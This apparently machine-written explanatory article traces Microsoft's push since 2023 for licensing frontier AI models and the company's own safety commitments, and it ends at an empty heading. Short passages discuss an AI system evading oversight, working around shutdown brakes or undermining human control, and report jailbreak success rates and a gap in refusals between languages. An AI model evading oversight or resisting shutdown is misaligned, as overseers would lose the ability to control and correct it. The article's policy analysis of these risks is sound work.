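# Microsoft's advocacy for licensing and government oversight of frontier AI models

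## What did Microsoft ask governments to do in 2023?

In May 2023, Microsoft asked governments to create a new agency to license the most capable AI models. Companies would need a licence before releasing such a model, and the data centres running it would need a separate one. Microsoft also asked for laws requiring "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

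A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In the spring of 2023, that meant GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, and a few rivals. In its papers from that year, Microsoft mostly used the phrase "highly capable AI model".

In July 2023, Microsoft publicly pledged to "support the development of a licensing regime" for highly capable models (Microsoft, 2023). A licence is a permission that a company must legally hold before it may train, release or host a covered model. The pledge was a voluntary commitment, which no law enforces, and it committed Microsoft to supporting a licensing law but not to anything the law would contain.

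Microsoft had a lot at stake. Its cloud business, Azure, rented out computing power that others used to train and run AI. It sold AI products, including the search assistant Bing Chat and the coding tool GitHub Copilot. It was also the main backer of OpenAI, for which it had built a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, acknowledged this in the speech that launched the proposals, also released as the podcast episode *Governing AI*: "The truth is we fit in at every layer."

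### The blueprint

*Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (Smith, 2023), a white paper that Microsoft published on 25 May, asked governments to do five things: build on existing safety frameworks, chiefly one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology; require safety brakes for AI in critical infrastructure; fit new laws to the technical layers of AI; promote transparency and academic access to computing; and form partnerships with companies to address the social problems that AI brings. The second and third proposals contain nearly all the new regulation.

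The layers are applications, models and data centres. For applications, Smith mostly wanted governments to enforce existing laws. A bank may not discriminate by race when it grants mortgages, even if an AI system makes the decision. Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration would need AI specialists to apply existing rules to new products, but in many areas they would not need new rules.

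Smith argued that models were different because their makers could not fully predict them. Larger models showed abilities that nobody had foreseen and that smaller versions had not shown. Microsoft had sometimes learned the limits of what a model could do only through controlled releases to users. Smith thought American developers had so far held themselves to high standards, but he did not want to rely on self-restraint and expected some later developers to be careless or hostile. He therefore endorsed the call for licensing that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made to Congress a week earlier, and asked for a new regulator to run the scheme.

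Smith wanted to require licences only for the small number of models that were very advanced or redefined the frontier, but he gave no figure for the threshold. He suggested starting with training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Regulators can work with that number, but it tracks ability only loosely. Smith expected it to become less useful as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. He wanted governments to replace it "in short order" with a threshold based on measured capabilities that matter for safety and security, though researchers still had to work out which capabilities those were.

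A licence holder would have to notify the regulator before large training runs, assess the model for dangerous or surprising capabilities, have internal and external experts test it extensively, and pass several checkpoints along the way. It would have to keep monitoring the model after release. How widely it could deploy the model would depend on the assessed risk and on how well users and regulators could manage any remaining risk.

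Microsoft proposed enforcing these rules at data centres, because frontier models need huge numbers of specialised chips and few facilities have them. To get its own licence, a data centre operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly for compliance with export controls.

Smith based his approach on banking's know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require banks to verify who their clients are, judge how risky they are and watch their transactions for signs of crime. He called the AI version KY3C, for cloud, customer and content. Developers of powerful models would have to know their cloud, which in practice means using licensed data centres. Whoever deals directly with a customer, whether developer, application provider or cloud operator, would have to know that customer, at least where the use is sensitive. The public should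 be able to recognise AI-generated content through labels on video and audio. Smith left open who would collect and keep the customer records.

### One model, from plan to release

Under Microsoft's proposals, a company planning to train a model more capable than any on the market would estimate the training compute and, if it exceeded the government's threshold, tell the agency about the run in advance. The company could rent space in a licensed data centre, or build its own and apply for a licence. Smith also suggested that data centre operators report any heavy use of computing that looks like a large training run, so that the regulator can investigate. These reports might reveal a run that the company had not disclosed.

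Alder assesses the model for dangerous capabilities at checkpoints during development. Alder's staff and outside experts test the finished model, and Alder reports the results to the agency. If the model meets the requirements, the agency licenses it for certain uses.

Alder may now offer the model to customers, but only from a licensed data centre. Either Alder or its cloud provider checks who the customers are when the use is sensitive. Alder monitors the model's behaviour, reports problems to the government, and exchanges information about attackers with the data centre and the regulator. If a power company wants to use the model to help run its grid, the safety-brake rules also apply.

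The example is vague about when Alder needs the licence because Smith described the timing in two ways. In one passage he wrote of a licence "to develop or deploy" a model, which suggests that Alder must hold it before training. But his chart of the scheme and his launch speech both tied the model's licence to deployment. The timing matters because thieves can steal a model that its developer has trained but never released. A licence required only at deployment would not protect against that, though the data centre's own licence might. Smith also said in the speech that licensing should move quickly enough not to slow innovation, but he set no deadline for the agency.

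### Safety brakes

Smith modelled his proposed safety brake for AI on the brake used in lifts. In 1854, the inventor Elisha Otis stood on a platform above a crowd at the New York World's Fair and cut the cable holding it, and his new brake caught the platform. City codes later required such brakes. Smith wanted brakes for AI in infrastructure to be developed and then made compulsory in the same way, preferably before an accident happened.

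He offered four criteria as a starting point for deciding which systems need a brake:

- the system takes decisions or actions that affect large-scale networks;
- it processes or directs physical inputs and outputs;
- it operates autonomously or semi-autonomously;
- it poses a significant risk of large-scale harm, whether physical, economic or environmental.

An AI system that balances the load on an electricity grid would presumably meet all four, but a chatbot that answers an electricity company's customers would not, even though both are used in the same industry.

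Developers of a covered system would have to build the brake in from the start. The brake could take different forms, but the system would need to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or shut down when it behaves in unintended ways. Operators, such as the power company, would have to test and monitor the system where they use it and prove that people stay in control at all times. The government would check that operators met these requirements.

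The data centre would provide a second way to stop the system. Covered systems could run only on licensed infrastructure, and the licence would require its operator to be able to intervene if the brake in the application failed. For example, if a power company could not slow the model or switch it off, the data centre operator could.

Smith himself raised the worry that a system more capable than people might foresee their responses and work around the brake. He answered that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down, and had concluded that neither was capable enough. For later models, he pointed to continued testing and the licensing scheme. The test results were a fair reason for calm in 2023, and continued testing offered a way to notice when that was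 no longer justified. But Smith gave no argument that the brake would stop a system capable of working around it, and results for two models from 2023 are very weak evidence about their successors.

### London, Brussels and the Senate

Smith took the proposals to Europe in June. He told a conference in London that a powerful model should probably pass a safety review and get a licence, "just like an aeroplane, a bus, and an automobile", according to City A.M.'s *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety*. In Brussels he asked for a voluntary code among the G7 countries (Smith, 2023, *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*). The code would include licensing and safety brakes, and the signatories would then write it into their national systems. Just as an airliner can fly from Brussels to New York without being refitted on the way, a system that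 one country had certified as safe could qualify as safe in another.

The closest thing to legislation came from two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley. Their framework, which Blumenthal's office published, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, companies would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents, and the oversight body could audit the companies.

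On 12 September 2023, Smith testified before the senators' subcommittee. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), he called the framework "a strong and positive step" and backed its licensing regime. He also repeated the proposals for safety brakes and KY3C almost unchanged.

The framework was broader than Microsoft's May proposal. It covered facial recognition, which is a use of AI, whereas the blueprint had mostly left uses to existing law. It also took as its example a model already on sale. Smith did not object, and after the hearing he told the news site GeekWire that licences should cover the applications "most powerful and most impactful on people's rights". It seems more likely that Smith was being agreeable about details he expected Congress to rework than that Microsoft had widened its request, because the testimony is also more tentative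 than the blueprint. In May Microsoft had "envisioned" advance notice of training runs, but by September it was describing such notice as something a licensing regime "may require".

Smith guessed that legislation might start to move in 2024. In September 2025 the same two senators introduced a new bill that would bar the deployment of advanced models until they meet safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

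In October 2023, Microsoft repeated its position in a formal submission on its AI safety policies for the British government's AI Safety Summit. It supported "a globally coordinated licensing regime" for developing and deploying highly capable frontier models (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft argued that under such a regime, governments could regularly assess and improve methods for identifying and managing risk, and licence holders would quickly report important findings to their regulators. It did not name a coordinating body. Judging by the Brussels text, it probably meant national licences that countries recognise among themselves, rather than licences issued by a single global body.

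### Objections to licensing

In *Microsoft: Advanced A.I. models need government regulation*, published in Fortune on the day of the launch, Kahn (2023) expected the proposal to be controversial because of concerns about regulatory capture, where regulated firms shape the rules to suit themselves.

Tom Wheeler is a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he argued that a licence is first of all an act of exclusion. Broadcasters had received theirs in return for duties to the public, such as fairness and a diversity of voices, and had then got those duties weakened or removed while keeping their protection from competitors. He expected the same from what he called the "Altman/Smith proposal". Wheeler still supported much of the plan. He wanted standards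 of behaviour for all AI, including the small models that a frontier licence would miss, and a new federal agency to enforce them. The essay discloses that Microsoft donates to Brookings.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued against licensing in general and did not discuss Microsoft's blueprint. They saw the lobbying for licences as a form of regulatory capture. They also thought market concentration was dangerous in itself, because when thousands of applications depend on one model, a security flaw in that model exposes them all.

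Smith replied that the blueprint covers only the few models at the frontier and leaves alone what he called the "rich ecosystem" of existing ones. That protects companies that don't aim to reach the frontier, but a newcomer trying to compete with OpenAI would face the notices, the outside testing and the licensed data centre requirement just as it became a threat. When GeekWire suggested that only some companies could afford to go through licensing, Smith said that a regime open to a small number of firms "would be a huge step backwards", but the blueprint has no mechanism to prevent one. Microsoft also promised to share its specialised knowledge to help governments set the threshold and the licence requirements. Governments would need that help, but accepting it can lead to regulatory capture.

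Microsoft stood to gain from licensing, but that does not show that licensing is a bad idea. Some other supporters did not stand to gain. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, urged lawmakers to require licences for models like GPT-4 and to hold developers liable for the harms their systems cause.

The objection from open models is harder to answer. A developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download and run it. As Kahn pointed out, such a developer can hardly know its customers. Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) gave the fullest version of the case, though it was criticising a different proposal, the white paper "Frontier AI Regulation", many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose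 model is safe in every use, any more than one can build a computer that nobody can misuse. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to deny people the model itself and offer them a narrow service instead. In his view, that leaves full access with a few companies, whose advantage over everyone else grows as the technology becomes more powerful, and a licensing board decides who may join them. Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of AI rather than its development. His position on infrastructure was close to Microsoft's, since he favoured compulsory disclosure and, for some connections, safety checks in advance.

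The blueprint offers little defence of its effect on open models. Models below the threshold would not need a licence, but those above it could run only in licensed data centres and for permitted uses. No developer can promise that for an open model, because anyone can copy the file. Smith acknowledged the difficulty to the Senate in September, when he listed "the impact to open source models" among the consequences that lawmakers must deeply consider, but he did not propose a solution.

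The data-centre licence could also have brought Microsoft business, because it would have sent developers to licensed facilities and Microsoft owned some of the most advanced data centres in the world. Smith wrote that a host need not be "a hyperscale cloud provider such as Microsoft". Infrastructure operators and model developers could build their own facilities and qualify, and developers would have several vendors to choose from. The scheme excluded nobody by name, but a large cloud company can spread the cost of compliance over many customers and a new entrant cannot. Smith gave no estimate of that cost.

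Others doubted the new agency. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that an AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict the many agencies that already have authority over AI. It recommended incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight instead. Kahn noted that Google had also not asked for a new agency that May, and preferred that existing regulators update their rules.

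Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licensing could work for a few years at most, because any given capability soon comes within reach of too many people to police. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold. Falcon, one of the best open language models of mid-2023, was trained in two months on fewer than 400 GPUs, which they estimated cost less than $1 million. This argument is in some tension with the complaint that licences crush competition, since a rule that can't be enforced wouldn't keep competitors out. The two can both hold if honest newcomers obey the law and others evade it.

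Falling costs also bring two of Smith's promises into conflict. He said that the scheme would cover only a few models and that its threshold would be based on dangerous capabilities. In 2023 both descriptions fit the same models. But if the threshold stays at a fixed level of danger, more models will cross it every year, including open and cheap ones, and a light regime for a handful of companies will become a heavy one for a whole industry. If the threshold rises with the frontier to keep the number small, models that needed a licence one year will not need one a few years later, even though they are no less dangerous.

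## What has Microsoft bound itself to, and who checks?

While Microsoft was asking for a licensing law, it was also making commitments about its own conduct. Most are voluntary. The main exception is the EU's Code of Practice, because a binding law backs it.

### The pledges of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, Microsoft and six other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models before release, with help from outside experts, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to share information about risks, let outsiders report vulnerabilities, develop labels for AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. At the same time, Microsoft made an additional pledge of its own to support licensing.

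The White House could not enforce these commitments. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, which might cover a flagrant breach, but a promise to share information is hard to break that clearly.

Microsoft publishes yearly figures on its safety work. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, ran more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before. Between July 2025 and June 2026, staff reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. Outsiders can't tell from these counts how often a review stopped or changed a release.

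Five days after the White House announcement, Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum aims to advance safety research, work out good practices for frontier developers and share what it learns with governments and academics. The members pay for it, and together with philanthropists they set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers. It mostly publishes technical reports and briefs, on topics such as setting risk thresholds and managing advanced cyber risks. Microsoft draws on these in its own rules, but the Forum has no authority to make a member follow them.

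### The Seoul commitments

The promises became more specific in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments hosted an AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that sixteen companies, including Microsoft, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, explain how the company chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the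 risk below its thresholds.

That is a strong promise, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Governments contribute to the thresholds only "as appropriate". The signatories may change their approach as long as they publish their reasons. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the agreement in the British announcement and added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

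### How Microsoft's framework works

Microsoft met the deadline with its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) and revised it a year later. The basic procedure did not change. The details below come from the current version, dated February 2026.

The framework governs models that Microsoft develops itself. It covers a model from another company, such as OpenAI, only if Microsoft fine-tunes it (trains it further) with more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Microsoft sells many products that run on other companies' models. Its general AI review programme covers them, but this framework mostly does not.

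Microsoft tracks five capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety:

- helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- helping someone carry out highly destructive cyberattacks;
- doing expert-level work autonomously, including AI research;
- undermining human control, so that people can no longer reliably direct the model or shut it down;
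- manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour at scale.

Testing for these directly is expensive, so Microsoft first screens a model for six general abilities that it regards as precursors, such as scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering. It uses only hard benchmarks, on which the best models typically score below 70%. It screens the model during and after the main phase of training, after the later phases, and before deployment, then at least every six months.

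A model that shows frontier abilities gets a deeper assessment, in which testers look for the most it can do. They may fine-tune it for the dangerous task, connect it to tools or run several copies together, and they should assume an attacker with realistic resources. Experts independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside evaluators. The assessors then rate the model low, medium, high or critical on each capability.

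One way a model can be rated high for autonomy is if it can "autonomously complete the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of expert humans". If a new Microsoft model reached that level, Microsoft would have to strengthen its security enough to keep out most cybercrime groups and disloyal insiders, for instance by encrypting the weights and limiting who can access them. It would also add safety measures, which might include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for abuse, or releasing it first to trusted users, and then reassess the model. If the rating was still high, Microsoft would have to do more. If it cannot reduce the risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can.

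Once the rating is medium or low, staff send a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of Microsoft's AI governance programme. Staff must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, that the model's benefits outweigh it, and that customers can use the model safely. The executives or their delegates make the final decision. Microsoft does not name the executives in the framework, but Brad Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council that oversees the programme. Internal auditors and the board provide further oversight. Under the 2023 blueprint, a government agency would also have had to license the model.

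The autonomy threshold also shows how much discretion the executives have. A medium rating means that a model can do a few hours of software work but needs human help with complex errors. If Microsoft had to reduce a high-rated model's abilities to that level, it could hardly sell a first-rate coding agent, and coding tools are an important part of its business. It seems more likely that Microsoft would count safeguards around the model, such as human approval of its actions, as lowering the risk. The wording allows this, since the assessors may consider the system around a model as well as the model itself. But then two companies could test the same model, find the same abilities and give it different ratings.

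The assessors also have flexibility because they may consider how much a model adds to what is already available, including open models. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a release makes the world more dangerous, but it also means that a capability Microsoft would treat as high risk today could pass next year if a competitor releases it first.

### An outside assessment

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. Six other companies had promised a framework but not published one. The assessors, from the research group SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

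Microsoft scored 18%, which was also the median. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the demanding standard only partly explains the low scores.

Microsoft did best on reducing risk (28%, the third-highest score), helped by specific security measures for high-risk models. It scored 25% on governance, 13% on analysing and evaluating risk, and 7% on identifying risks, where it tied with two other companies for the lowest score. None of the twelve companies had committed to a proper process for finding kinds of risk not already on its list. Most used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help counts as meaningful, and Microsoft's CBRN thresholds rely on that phrase.

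Stelling and colleagues scored companies on what they had written down, so the scores don't show whether a company follows its document or has good practices it left out. They also assessed the first version of Microsoft's document. The second version describes how Microsoft models possible routes to harm and searches for new risks, which would probably raise its weakest score.

### The EU Code

The European Union has gone furthest in turning such promises into duties. Its AI Act binds every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Companies can show compliance by signing and following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that don't sign must show it in some other way. Microsoft was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025 and accepted all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.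 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that make up training compute. For such a model, a signatory must:

- write a safety framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office;
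- assess at least four risks, namely CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation;
- decide in advance what level of risk it will accept;
- report to the AI Office on the model and its safeguards, and report serious incidents;
- use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. Through the AI Office it can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Microsoft, 3% of its revenue in the 2025 financial year would be more than $8 billion, a far larger penalty than any of its other undertakings carries.

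Microsoft's public evidence of compliance so far concerns the Code's transparency chapter. It was among the first companies to publish a training-data summary and model card under the Code, for its image generator MAI-Image-1. These documents are useful to customers and regulators, but they do not show how Microsoft handles the harder duties in the safety chapter.

### What changed in February 2026

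Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026, and in its change log it attributes the update to the EU Code and to new laws on frontier AI in California and New York. The revision added loss of control and harmful manipulation, the only two capabilities on the EU's list that the first version had left out.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | The same three, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
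| Models that Microsoft screens | Any above 10²⁶ operations in pre-training, and any that it expects to have frontier capabilities | Any that laws such as the EU AI Act treat as frontier models, and any that it substantially fine-tunes |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | When the model's risk profile changes materially |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

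The additions commit Microsoft to less than they appear to. For loss of control and manipulation, Microsoft gives no thresholds and writes that it is still researching how to test for them and what risk to accept. Nobody has a settled method for measuring either, but the Seoul commitments call for thresholds that make it possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. Without such thresholds, outsiders have nothing to check Microsoft against on these two risks.

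The change in scope should make more models qualify on compute, because the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of Microsoft's old one. But Microsoft also dropped its promise to screen any model it expected to be at the frontier, whatever its size. That promise would have covered a model that reached the frontier with little compute. The Commission can designate such a model itself, but only if it notices the model in time.

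Microsoft also dropped its promise to repeat the deeper assessment twice a year, and a mention of automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. In its transparency report, Microsoft says the revisions "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". If so, either it still repeats the assessments but no longer promises to, or it had not been repeating them before the revisions, perhaps because no model had reached the deeper assessment. No public record shows which is true.

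The framework now has more force than a voluntary document in one respect. As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a precise promise is easier to break.

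### Government testers and a new model

In May 2026 Microsoft agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test its models, the first under a memorandum of understanding and the second under a collaboration agreement. Evaluators with national security expertise can try to misuse the models or get around their safeguards, then tell Microsoft what to fix. This improves on self-assessment because government testers may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a company does not. But they can only advise Microsoft, which decides whether to release a model. No published results yet show what the testers found or what Microsoft did about it.

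A month later Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, introduced MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model for mathematics, coding and business use. Selected customers got it first, and Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) dates the public preview to 12 August. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), says human raters placed the model slightly above Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and slightly below Claude Opus 4.6 in order of preference.

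The developers' red teamers ran more than 2,170 attack scenarios, each over several turns of conversation, and fed the results back into training. In the categories they considered most urgent, attacks on the final model succeeded about 22% less often than before the fixes. Microsoft's central AI Red Team and outside firms tested the model separately and found, for example, that it gave answers in Yoruba and Burmese that it refused to give in English.

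But Microsoft AI also wrote that structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which are central to the framework's deeper assessment, were "out of scope for this release", and gave no reason. Red teaming of the kind it did measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, while a capability test measures how much help the model could give if it didn't refuse. The most sophisticated group of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded 27% of the time, similar to the rates for the Claude models in the same test, so nobody can rely on refusals to make up for a missing capability test.

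This may not have broken any promise. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. MAI-Thinking-1 has about 35 billion active parameters and was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning, which gives roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a little below the EU's threshold and far below California's. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but Microsoft has not published how much, so the model may or may not fall under the framework. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives no risk rating under the framework and does not mention whether the model went through the initial screening.

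Microsoft could have answered the question with one sentence in the model card, saying either that the model was below the threshold or that it had passed the screening and needed no further tests. Microsoft AI has since announced more models in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), so the question will come up again.

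## Has Microsoft kept asking for binding rules?

After 2023, Brad Smith kept calling publicly for AI regulation, but he said less about what the rules should contain and appears to have stopped explicitly asking for licences. In 2025, Microsoft reportedly lobbied for a law that would have stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years. Smith became more specific again in 2026, after the US government began holding back new models without publishing any rules for doing so.

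### Milk cartons and state bills

In a February 2024 Euronews interview, *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life*, Smith asked whether the most powerful technology in the world shouldn't have at least as much regulation as a carton of milk. Windows Central quotes a fuller version, in which he asked for "at least as much safety regulation". He also repeated his call for an emergency brake and warned against "onerous administration that would drive up costs". He said Microsoft could afford such costs, but start-ups might not be able to.

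The milk comparison commits Microsoft to very little, because food law ranges from labelling to dairy inspection and Smith did not say which parts he wanted for AI. He had been more specific nine months earlier, when he asked for an agency, a threshold and two kinds of licence.

Meanwhile, lawmakers in California and New York were writing bills. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing to train such a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which became law in 2025, are less demanding and mainly require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

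Microsoft does not appear to have taken a public position on any of the three. Its silence on SB 1047 is the most surprising, because the bill's shutdown and customer-identification rules closely resembled parts of Microsoft's own blueprint. Microsoft may have had good reasons, since the bill also let the state's attorney general sue developers, and Smith had asked for a national regulator, which a state cannot provide. But Smith did not publicly give these reasons. The silence also does not show that Microsoft was neutral, because companies often work on bills through trade associations.

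Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The US has no federal law on frontier models, so state laws are the closest it has to the binding rules Microsoft had asked for.

### The Senate hearing of May 2025

On 8 May 2025, Smith testified to the Senate Commerce Committee alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. The hearing was about competition with China. Axios summed up the witnesses' message as minimal regulation and maximum government support.

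Smith's requests were mostly about helping the industry grow. In his written testimony, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI*, he asked the government to issue permits faster for the energy projects that AI needs and to open more of its data for training. He argued that infrastructure built 50 years ago could not meet new electricity demand. At the hearing, he defended public funding for research and discussed export controls, which the Trump administration was then rewriting. In his view, the country whose technology other countries adopt most widely will win the AI race, so American companies needed to be able to export "with the right rules".

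Neither Axios nor Reuters reports any request for model licences. Both accounts are short, but a call for licensing would have stood out before a committee whose chairman, Ted Cruz, said that even "standards" was "a code word for regulation". In September 2023, by contrast, Smith (2023) named AI safety and security, including licensing, as the first of three goals for Congress.

Altman had changed his position more openly than Smith. Two years after asking Congress to license powerful models, he asked for a single, light-touch federal framework. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether the industry could regulate itself, Altman answered that some policy was good but "it's easy for it to go too far". Smith did not disown licensing in the same way, at least in these reports, but talked about other things.

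### The moratorium

A month later Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state laws that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The ban was part of President Trump's budget bill, which he wanted passed by 4 July. Preemption normally means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The ban was an extreme form of preemption because it would have blocked state laws without putting federal safety rules in their place.

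The Financial Times reported that Microsoft had joined Google, Meta and Amazon in urging the Senate to approve it. Singh (2025), in *Regulation 'done properly' can speed up AI development, says Microsoft's chief scientist*, paired that report with remarks by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist and a former adviser to President Biden. At a meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Horvitz urged scientists to explain to government agencies that guidance, regulation and reliability controls help the field advance. He warned against "bumper stickers that say no regulation because it's going to slow us down" and said regulation "can speed us up done properly".

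Press coverage treated this as criticism of the moratorium, and it was hard to read it any other way that month. But in the remarks that Singh quotes, Horvitz argues against a slogan and mentions neither the bill nor Microsoft's lobbying. The remarks show that the case against the moratorium had a senior supporter inside Microsoft, though calling them a public revolt would overstate them.

Singh quotes Fred Humphries, a Microsoft corporate vice president, defending the company by saying the country could not risk "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". This is a reasonable argument for one national standard, and it fits what Smith said in Brussels in 2023, when he wanted a system certified in one country to qualify in others. It is a much weaker argument for the moratorium, because ending a conflict between state rules does not require leaving the whole country without rules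 for a decade.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. In its original form, the moratorium would probably have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which were not yet law. Microsoft does not appear to have said since then what federal safety rules it would want in exchange for preemption, so Humphries's remark is still the clearest public evidence of its position.

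### Regulation without a law

In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, Smith sounded relaxed about the lack of legislation. According to Hersey (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*, he said that AI companies know the right thing to do while governments debate laws. Hersey's examples are child safety and the future of work, so Smith may not have been thinking of frontier models. Still, the remark fits poorly with the blueprint, where he had declined to rely on developers' self-restraint.

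The US government began intervening directly in June 2026. An executive order that month set up a voluntary review of models before release and explicitly avoided a licensing system. The Commerce Department also used export-control law that month to make Anthropic withdraw its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6 and give early access only to partners the government had vetted. Both restrictions had eased by early July, when Nolan (2026) interviewed Smith during a United Nations AI summit in Geneva for *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*.

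Smith told Nolan that nobody wanted to be heard calling for regulation, but that the US already had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He thought officials were right to respond to an urgent security risk, and that frontier models do need an assessment before release, but he objected to how officials had acted. By his account, the government asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market, and when Anthropic refused, officials used the only regulatory tool they had.

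Legal experts doubted that export controls, which Congress never designed for models that people use over the internet, would have survived a court challenge. The government had not published its criteria for choosing trusted partners or models to vet, and it had put two companies through different processes within weeks.

Smith also had a commercial reason to want clearer rules. Politicians in Europe and Canada took the withdrawal as a warning about relying on American technology, and one French politician compared it to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Smith thought they had misread it, since the government had meant to cut off everyone's access. But he accepted that foreign customers would not buy American services without "certainty of supply". Microsoft sells cloud and AI services around the world, so a government that can withdraw a model overnight without publishing its reasons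 threatens the company's sales.

The Anthropic episode was close to the situation the 2023 licensing scheme was meant for. Officials believed a model was dangerous and its developer would not withdraw it. A licensing agency could have refused permission or limited the model's uses, based on criteria that Anthropic knew in advance. Yet in Nolan's account Smith does not propose a licence. In terms that could describe almost any law, he asks for a government that is not "heavy-handed" but has "enough of a touch" to do what it needs to do.

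The federal government's informal oversight of frontier models kept growing. In September, the White House again asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models. By October, the administration had a framework for frontier models but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who may read it.

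### What Smith and Nadella asked for in autumn 2026

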